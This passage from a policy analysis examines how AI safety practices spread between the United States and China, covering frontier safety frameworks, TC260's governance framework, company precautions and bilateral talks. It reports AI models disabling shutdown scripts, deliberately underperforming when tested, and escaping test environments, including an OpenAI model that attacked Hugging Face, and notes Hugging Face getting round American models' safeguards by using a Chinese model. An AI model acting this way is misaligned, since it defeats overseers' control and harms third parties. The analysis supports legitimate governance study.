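Both competition and emulation fit this account. The banks wanted foreign licences, while the regulators wanted respect in a committee that China had joined only in 2009. Competition fits better because the banks valued a good reputation mainly for the business it would bring. This commercial motive is weaker in some other countries. Jones (2020) notes in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* that governments whose small banks have yet to enter foreign markets also adopt rules designed for banks with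 trillions of dollars in assets.

Other Asian governments complied mainly for show. In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which came under intense pressure to adopt international financial standards after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. He found that their compliance was "mock" to varying degrees because real compliance would have been very costly for private companies.

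Knaack's findings are more consistent with Walter's than they first appear. China exceeded the standard where compliance was cheap, but it showed little enthusiasm for international efforts to regulate shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banking system). Shadow banking supplied 30% of new credit in China in 2013, so controlling it would have been expensive.

Knaack could not check whether Chinese banks reported their finances honestly. In 2019 regulators took over Baoshang Bank, a regional lender that turned out to be insolvent even though its last published accounts had looked healthy. The evidence that China adopted the written rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that all its banks followed them.

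### What happens when great powers disagree

Basel III also tested Drezner's well-known prediction about global rules. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that governments with large markets, by which he then meant the United States and the EU, set the rules that others follow. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation.

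The Internet Governance Project summarises four predicted outcomes. If the great powers agree and other states don't strongly object, they create a common standard that works. If other states do strongly object, the great powers set up a "club" standard with those willing to join. If the great powers disagree and each has a group of allies, they create rival standards. If they disagree and the remaining states are also divided, the result is a sham standard, which exists on paper but can't be enforced.

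Drezner later argued that China had become a great power with economic interests unlike those of rich countries, so he expected rival or sham standards in finance. Knaack's findings contradict that forecast but support Drezner's point that governments weigh the cost of adjusting to a rule. Knaack adds that China's share of global finance was too small for it to lead.

China has much more influence in AI, so rival or sham standards are more likely in this field. Both sides could endorse "human control" without agreeing how to test for it, which would make it a sham standard. Rival standards are more likely where each country exports its own AI systems along with its rules.

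### How autocracies copy one another

Great powers can also spread whole systems of government. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky found that the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism followed sudden shifts in strength among the leading states, even after he accounted for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. Democracy spread after the First World War, for example, and fascism gained imitators in the 1930s as Germany grew stronger and the democracies struggled with the Depression.

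Gunitsky describes three ways this happens. A rising power can impose its system by force, win over other states with trade and aid, or attract imitators because its success suggests that its system works. He calls the last emulation, though it is closer to learning as defined here. Powerful states can also block change. Garrett and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union, which held back democracy in East Germany until 1989.

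Thomas Ambrosio's *Constructing a Framework of Authoritarian Diffusion* (2010) distinguishes authoritarian practices that autocrats copy because they seem effective from those they copy because other states have come to accept them. The two reasons correspond roughly to learning and emulation.

Russia's 2012 "foreign agent" law is a good example of such copying. It required groups that received foreign money and took part in politics to register as foreign agents, and Kyrgyzstan passed a very similar law in 2024. Russian officials defended their law by pointing to an American one from 1938, so a government can use a rival's law to justify a quite different one.

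Autocrats also study foreign uprisings to prevent them at home. *Diffusion-Proofing* (2013), by Karrie Koesel and Valerie Bunce, describes how Russian and Chinese leaders responded to uprisings in former Soviet states and the Arab world by tightening political controls. Gilardi reports Weyland's related finding that autocrats may respond to a democratic revolution abroad with early reforms or repression.

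Researchers rarely know what these governments said to each other, and similar laws may simply reflect similar fears of revolt. But the research suggests that autocrats learn most readily when a lesson helps them stay in power. They may therefore prefer an AI safety rule that lets officials see what laboratories are building to one that relies on independent auditors.

### Twelve cases compared

The table covers twelve cases in which a policy reached a rival state, an authoritarian state or both. In each case adoption began before 2020, which leaves enough time to see what followed. The coding uses these rules:

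- A peer rival expected conflict with the states the policy came from, and those states could not dominate it.
- The leading mechanism is the one without which the state would most likely not have adopted the policy, or would have adopted it much later.
- Depth is the furthest level of adoption that outsiders could confirm.
- Evidence is strong if it clearly favours the leading mechanism over the alternatives, moderate if another mechanism remains plausible, and weak if it shows little about why the state acted.

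| Adopter | Policy | Relation to the source | Leading mechanism | Depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Western-style containment at Loviisa, 1970s | Peer rival | Competition | Practice, but only abroad | Strong |
| Soviet Union | Coded nuclear locks, after 1962 | Peer rival | Learning | Practice | Weak |
| Soviet Union | Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Peer rival | Learning | Practice | Moderate |
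| Soviet Union | Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Peer rival | Emulation | Commitment | Weak |
| China | Montreal Protocol, 1991 | Authoritarian only | Coercion | Practice | Strong |
| China | Air safety, 1990s and 2000s | Authoritarian, partly a rival | Learning | Practice | Moderate |
| China | Car exhaust limits, 2000 | Authoritarian only | Competition | Written rule | Moderate |
| China | Basel III, 2012 | Authoritarian, partly a rival | Competition | Written rule | Moderate |
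| Russia | Money-laundering rules, 2001 | Weaker former rival | Coercion | Written rule | Strong |
| Iran | Money-laundering rules, from 2016 | Weaker rival | Coercion | Written rule, incomplete | Moderate |
| Many autocracies | Human rights treaties | Authoritarian only | Emulation | Commitment | Moderate |
| Governments that rigged elections | Election observers | Authoritarian only | Emulation | Practice, in part | Moderate |

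Learning was the leading mechanism in two of the four cases involving peer rivals, competition and emulation in one each, and coercion in none. In the other eight cases, coercion led in three, competition and emulation in two each, and learning in one.

Coercion and emulation have probably reached weaker authoritarian states most often. They would account for a larger share if we counted countries instead of cases, because financial blacklists, human rights treaties and election observers each reached dozens of states. Learning is slightly ahead among peer rivals, but that lead depends on two cases, and the evidence for one is weak.

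The absence of coercion among peer rivals is a more reliable finding, because it fits Drezner's theory of sanctions and at least one famous attempt at coercion failed. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. The Soviet government rejected the resulting trade agreement, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

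### Where the coding could change

Several cases could reasonably go in another category. Finland, the buyer at Loviisa, was not a rival of the Soviet Union, although the safety standard and some of the technology came from the West. The limits on missile defences and the ban on biological weapons were negotiated, so a strict definition of diffusion would exclude both. That would leave only two cases between peer rivals, and the Soviet Union may have invented its nuclear locks independently.

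China's relationship with the United States is also hard to classify. If China already counted as a peer rival in the 2000s, air safety would be a third case of learning among peer rivals, and Basel III would be a second case of competition. A researcher who put more weight on American flight restrictions could instead classify air safety as coercion. Election observation could also count as coercion, because some governments invited observers partly to obtain aid.

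### How far to trust the comparison

Each mechanism leads in three of the twelve cases. This even split probably reflects how the cases became well known, since scholars often choose a case because it illustrates a particular mechanism. The differences between peer rivals and other states are more informative than the totals, but the sample is too small for a statistical test.

*Policy diffusion in global biodiversity conservation* (Cheung, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies the same four mechanisms to conservation policy amid the rivalry between the United States and China. It suggests that the rivalry could sometimes help, for example if the two competed to offer better incentives for capturing carbon dioxide. But its cases illustrate the mechanisms and do not test them against each other. Its main example of coercion is a possible American trade sanction against Mexico to protect a rare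 porpoise, which provides little evidence about China.

One case from Cheung and colleagues is closer to the question here. In 2015 China agreed with the United States to ban ivory imports and exports and to phase out its domestic trade. They classify this as emulation because China wanted to improve its international reputation, although it also had domestic reasons. Adding this case to the table would put emulation ahead overall, so the ranking is fragile.

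Successful adoptions also leave better records than failures. A treaty or a new regulator produces documents, but a government that considers a foreign rule and rejects it may leave no public record. The table includes one incomplete adoption, Iran's, but no case in which a state ignored a rival's policy entirely.

This bias affects learning in particular, because researchers often recognise learning by the change in practice that follows it. If Chinese officials studied an American safety test, found it convincing and did nothing, the case would probably not appear in a table like this one. All three learning cases reached observed practice, but this may not mean that learning leads to deeper adoption than the other mechanisms.

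The Chinese and Russian adoptions in the table took place between 1991 and 2012, when the United States was unusually powerful. Gunitsky's research suggests that other states are especially likely to copy a leading power at such times. China is much stronger now, so American pressure and the American example may both have less influence.

Many of these policies spread through several mechanisms at once. Pressure brought China into the Montreal Protocol, for example, and outside monitoring later improved its compliance. In aviation, the fear of losing American routes made China more willing to accept foreign help, and years of training then changed how its pilots and inspectors worked. China might have shown less interest in the training without that pressure, and might have improved only its written rules if the training had not followed.

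## Which AI safety practices have reached China, and by what route?

The older cases took decades. AI safety practices have had only about three years to reach China, but several already have. Chinese companies have signed safety commitments, a laboratory in Shanghai has published a frontier safety framework, and in 2026 two developers took precautions because their models were so good at hacking. Many more practices have been written down than carried out, though, and some that look American may have originated in China.

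### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to write their own frameworks. Each agreed to name the levels of risk it would not tolerate, explain how it would stay below them, and hold back any model that it could not keep below them. Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2025).

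Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments. These came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a state research institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The promises included setting up safety teams, attacking their own models in tests and disclosing more about them. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. Companies may have found a Chinese version easier to sign than one from a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea.

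The alliance reissued its commitments in July 2025, slightly expanded to say a little more about frontier risks. AI Frontiers treats DeepSeek's absence this time as a warning sign, but it may not be one, because the new text can also be read as a plan for future work, and DeepSeek was reportedly among the companies that disclosed that month how they had carried out the original commitments.

The first Chinese document that closely resembles an American frontier safety framework also appeared that July. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation. It sets out how to monitor and manage the risks of advanced models, and they published test results for Chinese and foreign models alongside it. Until then, Chinese researchers had done little work on dangers such as models that deceive people or help spread biological weapons.

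The Shanghai laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is the most direct evidence of foreign influence, because a laboratory might decide on its own to test for deception but would not independently write the same software as another. The practice travelled partly through Britain, so Chinese engineers could run the tests themselves without having to trust an American company's results.

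| Step | Chinese organisations involved | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 1 frontier developer | Signed |
| Industry alliance commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | Signed |
| Shanghai framework, July 2025 | 1 state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI | Published a framework and test results |
| Commitments on AI agents, 2026 | 13 companies | Signed |

The last row comes from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The commitments followed a surge of official concern about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

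AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. Z.ai then became somewhat more open, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credited five developers, all American or American-owned, with publishing or updating fuller frameworks.

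American companies are therefore well ahead in writing frameworks, but the summer index also says they have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A Chinese company that copied one faithfully would still have a good deal of freedom to release whatever it wanted.

State bodies do some of the safety testing in China. CAICT expanded its safety benchmark in 2026 to cover frontier risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register for that year's assessments. If only willing companies register, the results could make the industry look more careful than it is.

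Concordia AI runs independent tests on a monitoring platform. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. More commitments have evidently not kept measured risk down, though it might have risen faster without them.

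### The government's framework in three versions

The Chinese government also has a framework. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks and recommended measures for everyone who builds or uses AI, rather than one developer's plan. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, produces it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and has published a new version every September since 2024.

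| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future danger | Prevention becomes a guiding principle | Keeps the principle and describes behaviour already reported in models |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Open release can spread flaws and help criminals build harmful models | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy |
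| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a risk-management appendix |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0* warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. Version 3.0 (2026) cites industry reports of models already behaving in dangerous ways. In these reports, some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep running after being told to shut down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

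The last example resembles a July 2026 accident that Graylin and colleagues describe, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. TC260 names no company, but if the drafters had this incident in mind, they were learning from a rival's accident.

The preface goes further and warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. A few years ago, this was mainly a concern of Western safety researchers.

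Version 3.0 is more even-handed on open models than the table suggests. It also criticises closed models, because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders struggle to audit them. This balance suits a country whose companies lead in open models. According to Tech Policy Press, Xi Jinping's speech to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 was similarly balanced, encouraging open source but also calling for AI to stay secure and controllable.

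The new category for agents covers problems such as excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. In a state television interview published by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng linked the change to the fact that software acting by itself online can now cause harm in the physical world.

Wen also explained that regulators can use a voluntary text as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives companies a reason to measure themselves against it first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs interpreted the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while issuing few new binding rules.

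In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website, one of the drafters describes a testing system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. But an official from the CAC's technical centre says in the same report that China still needs routine specialist tests for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

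China has added binding rules on other subjects. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, and other measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These committees could in principle stop a dangerous project. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a 2025 change to the Cybersecurity Law put AI into a major statute but gave developers no new binding duties.

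### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can refer to a model that obeys its operators, a network that resists hackers or a society without unrest. Guo and Zhang compared official texts and found that the United States, the EU and China also attach different aims to the English word "safety". Two governments can therefore both promise "AI safety" but test for different things.

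TC260's framework shows how broad the Chinese meaning of "safety" is. Version 3.0 lists models that deceive their testers among the risks of AI. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, which an American laboratory would regard as a trade dispute.

"Loss of control" is a more specific phrase, but its meaning is uncertain too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July speech, one contributor identifies the speech as Xi's first known public mention of the loss-of-control risk specific to AI. The contributor doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what people intend. Xi might have meant an agent that misuses its permissions, a more familiar security problem.

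Tests are therefore better evidence of diffusion than vocabulary is. The Shanghai laboratory's work with Inspect shows that some Chinese researchers mean much the same thing by "safety" as their British colleagues do, which a regulator's use of the word does not show.

### How China got a safety institute

In February 2025, during the week of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

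A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese figures took part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. This made the subject more respectable in China. Britain and the United States then founded AI safety institutes, and Chinese experts with good foreign contacts wanted a Chinese body that could talk to them.

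CnAISDA's best-known leaders had influence at home as well as abroad. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. CnAISDA links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, rather than following the British model of a new government agency. This structure spared Beijing from having to choose among competing organisations. Canada and France had also built their institutes from existing centres.

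Singer and colleagues found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, though an official from China's main planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it.

The founders and the government seem to have had different reasons. Singer and colleagues think the founders are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, which fits learning. They think the government gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, which fits emulation. The name, the launch at a foreign summit and the lack of a budget support this view of the government's motives.

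Some evidence also points to a domestic origin. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took as a sign that China would create a testing institute. CnAISDA is not such a system, but if Beijing later builds one to inspect Chinese laboratories, the 2024 call may explain it better than the foreign institutes do.

### What three companies did in 2026

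Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability with that of American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai stressed the benefits for defenders, arguing that the world needed an "open shield" against attackers, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

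Delaying release helps less with an open model than with a closed one. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on how many weaknesses defenders fix before the weights are released.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. In October it announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and exercises, while keeping general coding skills. It did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

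Moonshot gave up some of the model's hacking ability, but its stated aim is to avoid extending the frontier. That limit rises as the best closed models get better at hacking, so an open model can improve too and stay within it.

The method suits open models because users can remove a model's safeguards but would find it harder to teach the model knowledge it never learned. A determined user could still do so. OpenAI had used a similar method in August 2025, when it filtered some material on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from the training data of its open models.

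Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to an internal email described in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department is to make sure that models act as people intend and stay within safety limits. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats a Chinese press report that no other frontier laboratory in China had a similar department.

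ByteDance said it set up an AI safety team because models were becoming more capable and autonomous. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), the company promises a long-term investment and plans to recruit 10 researchers. The department shares the name "Preparedness" with OpenAI's framework, so its founders had probably looked at how American laboratories organise this work. Ten researchers could do useful tests, but they could stop a risky release only if managers listened to them, and a delay or a cancelled feature would be evidence of that.

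### Which route fits each practice?

The table gives the mechanism that best fits each practice and the main reason to doubt it. Most of these judgements are tentative, because companies and ministries rarely publish how they reach decisions.

| Practice | Depth in late 2026 | Likeliest mechanism | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments | Public commitment, with some company disclosures | Emulation | A state-linked alliance organised them, so companies may have signed to please officials |
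| Shanghai framework and tests | Written rule and observed tests, at one laboratory | Learning | Publishing during a major conference also brought prestige |
| TC260's warnings on loss of control | Written guidance | Learning | China has long wanted technology to be "controllable" |
| CnAISDA | An organisation with few domestic duties | Emulation | Its founders had been worried about AI for years |
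| Delayed weights for GLM-5.3 | Observed practice, one release | Learning | Z.ai could see the danger in its own test results |
| Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Observed practice, one release | Learning | Beijing was preparing export controls on hacking tools |
| ByteDance's safety department | A new team, no published results | Learning | Its name and publicity could equally suggest emulation |
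| Grading AI incidents | Written guidance | Independent choice | Foreign governments were working on incident reporting too |

The timing of Moonshot's change makes China's published draft of the export controls an unlikely cause. Moonshot announced the change about a week after China proposed the controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. But a developer cannot take data out of a finished model, so Moonshot must have decided before it finished training. It may still have expected some such rule, since the press had reported in July that Beijing was considering controls.

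Competition could also have motivated Moonshot, since a laboratory that earns money abroad has reason to fear that foreign governments will restrict Chinese models as hacking tools. If this was its main motive, we would expect it to take less care with models it sells only in China.

Z.ai and Moonshot both had an American example to follow, but neither company's stated reason shows that it copied Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model set off a debate about how to control access to such systems, and Anthropic released a more heavily safeguarded counterpart. Chinese developers surely knew about this, but a laboratory that finds its own model breaking into computers might decide to be careful without any example.

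A participant in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change in the Chinese government's thinking largely to the development of the technology, and then to groups in China that brought the risks to leaders' attention. If so, Chinese and foreign practices are similar partly because China worked on the same problems independently. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) supports a mixed explanation. It reports that warnings from Anthropic researchers drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

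Before foreign ideas about AI safety arrived, Chinese developers had already learned to sample training data and test a model's answers for forbidden material in order to comply with the country's content rules. A laboratory that does this already has staff, test sets and a habit of checking before release, so it can add questions about bombs or computer viruses with fairly little extra work. Testing before release is therefore partly Chinese in origin, while tests for deception or self-copying owe much more to foreign research.

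Incident grading draws even more on domestic practice. Chinese officials have long sorted floods, epidemics and industrial accidents by severity, with a planned response for each level. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide that takes much the same approach to AI incidents. The guide would probably have looked similar even without incident reports from American companies.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees tighter rules and a willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world will use and who will write the rules. If she is right, China is being careful because this helps it win customers and influence, which counts as competition if it hopes to outdo the United States. Her argument explains government policy better than it explains Moonshot's decision to weaken one model.

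Coercion does not appear in the table because no foreign government made any of these practices a condition of something China wanted. American chip controls did not require any safety measures. Beijing's pressure on its own companies may still have influenced several of the decisions above.

### Two views from the same conference

Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 and published their impressions side by side. Graylin saw safety at Chinese laboratories as mainly a matter of compliance, while Triolo thought China was building a serious system for evaluating advanced models.

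Triolo gives most attention to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It trains large models itself, so its engineers know first-hand how they work. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models, and its director described a process that checks capabilities, safety, tool use and agent behaviour throughout a model's development. Institutes in Beijing focus more on deciding which risks matter. One of them has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to catastrophic risks.

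The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing the companies that build most leading models and Triolo was describing the institutes that could test them. The institutes could be good at testing even if the companies do only the safety work required of them. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could legally demand access to an Alibaba or DeepSeek model before its release, or that a bad test result would automatically affect regulators' approval. The laboratory also competes with some of the developers it might have to evaluate.

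Other evidence from before the conference supports Graylin. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Events since July have weakened his view somewhat. Z.ai and Moonshot both took precautions against hacking that seem to go beyond routine compliance, and TC260 gave loss of control more space in September than it had before. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, concludes that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But the precautions visible to outsiders address misuse by hackers. ByteDance's department is the main sign that a large commercial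 laboratory is also investing in keeping models under control, and it is too new to judge.

The United States also has a gap between expertise and authority. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. Better evidence that Triolo is right would be a case in which a Chinese institute's test results delayed a commercial model that its developer wanted to release.

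### Has anything travelled from China to the United States?

There is no clear case yet of an American government or laboratory adopting a safety practice because China did so first. The most plausible candidate is official testing before release. China introduced its security assessments in 2023, and in June 2026 an American executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities. But the American process is voluntary and concerns cyberattacks, while the Chinese assessments grew out of content control. The existing abilities of American models also gave American officials a more obvious reason to act than China's example did.

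Chinese work has entered documents that foreign experts read. China Daily reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* highlighted version 2.0 of TC260's framework and the 17 companies' commitments. American readers could learn from this work, but its inclusion does not show that any of them have done so.

Chinese models have had a more direct influence. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's model, safeguards on American models blocked the work as hacking, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hall (2026) argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of such models exposes the limits of developer-controlled safeguards. American laboratories might respond by making it easier for trusted defenders to use their models. They would then be reacting to competition from a Chinese product rather than copying a Chinese safety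 rule.

Moonshot's filtering could become a better example. American companies also release open-weight models with safeguards that users can remove. If one of them began filtering hacking material out of its training data and cited Moonshot's results, a safety practice would have spread from the United States to China and back, changing form along the way.

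## Have talks between Washington and Beijing moved any safety practice?

Most AI safety practices that have reached China came through companies, research institutes and individual experts. Talks between the American and Chinese governments have so far produced promises of human control over weapons and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. There is no clear public evidence that a laboratory in either country has tested a model, delayed a release or reported an accident because of the talks.

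### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Their official summaries of the talks are rather different. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the meeting made no meaningful progress and notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

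Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the agreement added China's public commitment, but no inspections. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (May 2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. The talks did come first, but the leaders could have reached the same understanding through nuclear diplomacy.

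The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that they would set up an official dialogue, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese ambassador in Washington had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

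### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

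Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel at the end of Xi's state visit that week. Their texts almost match, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text said "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) summarises, still called it AI.

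Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This was the closest the talks had come to a safety practice, but Bessent was describing what the American side expected, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

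### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate round in November or, if they did, what it produced. They had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met privately, postponed the session or decided that a meeting between the two presidents was enough.

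Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but how far depends on which of his descriptions is right. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first referred to "any military decisions" and later, in the same interview, to launching a "major military operation". The first description could cover each target that an AI system selects, while the second might require only that a person order the attack.

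*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that the presidents had also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The report is weak evidence of a new safety rule because it does not describe the guardrails. On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

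### Why did both governments return to the table?

Many commentators credit Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities caused alarm in April 2026, with the sudden return of AI safety to the agenda. ChinaTalk drew this link in its preview of the May summit. The timing and Bessent's concern about powerful models reaching non-state actors both fit this explanation, but it is an inference about the two governments' motives.

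Chinese experts were paying attention to Mythos by 13 May, when the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited the model in an essay calling for China and the United States to manage AI risks together. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models and that month's executive order on voluntary testing show that such models affected US policy, but both came after the agreement to hold talks.

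Chinese interest in talks also predates Mythos. Concordia AI reports that in January Zhao Hai, a scholar at a state research academy, called for reviving the official dialogue, and that in February the former diplomat Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. So Mythos probably explains more of the change in Washington than in Beijing.

In May Bessent said the talks were about non-state actors, but by September he was proposing alerts about AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a plausible reason for the change. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the attackers as a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously. It is harder for a rival to dismiss an accident of this kind as propaganda than to dismiss a warning.

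In May, two months before the attack, two Chinese scholars, Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong, had already proposed ways for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. The governments mentioned neither Mythos nor Hugging Face in the sentences announcing the channel.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, is somewhat better evidence of Chinese thinking after the attack. It said both sides would need to know quickly if a model escaped or got out of control. This suggests that people close to the talks had such accidents in mind, but it does not show that the Hugging Face attack changed the Chinese position.

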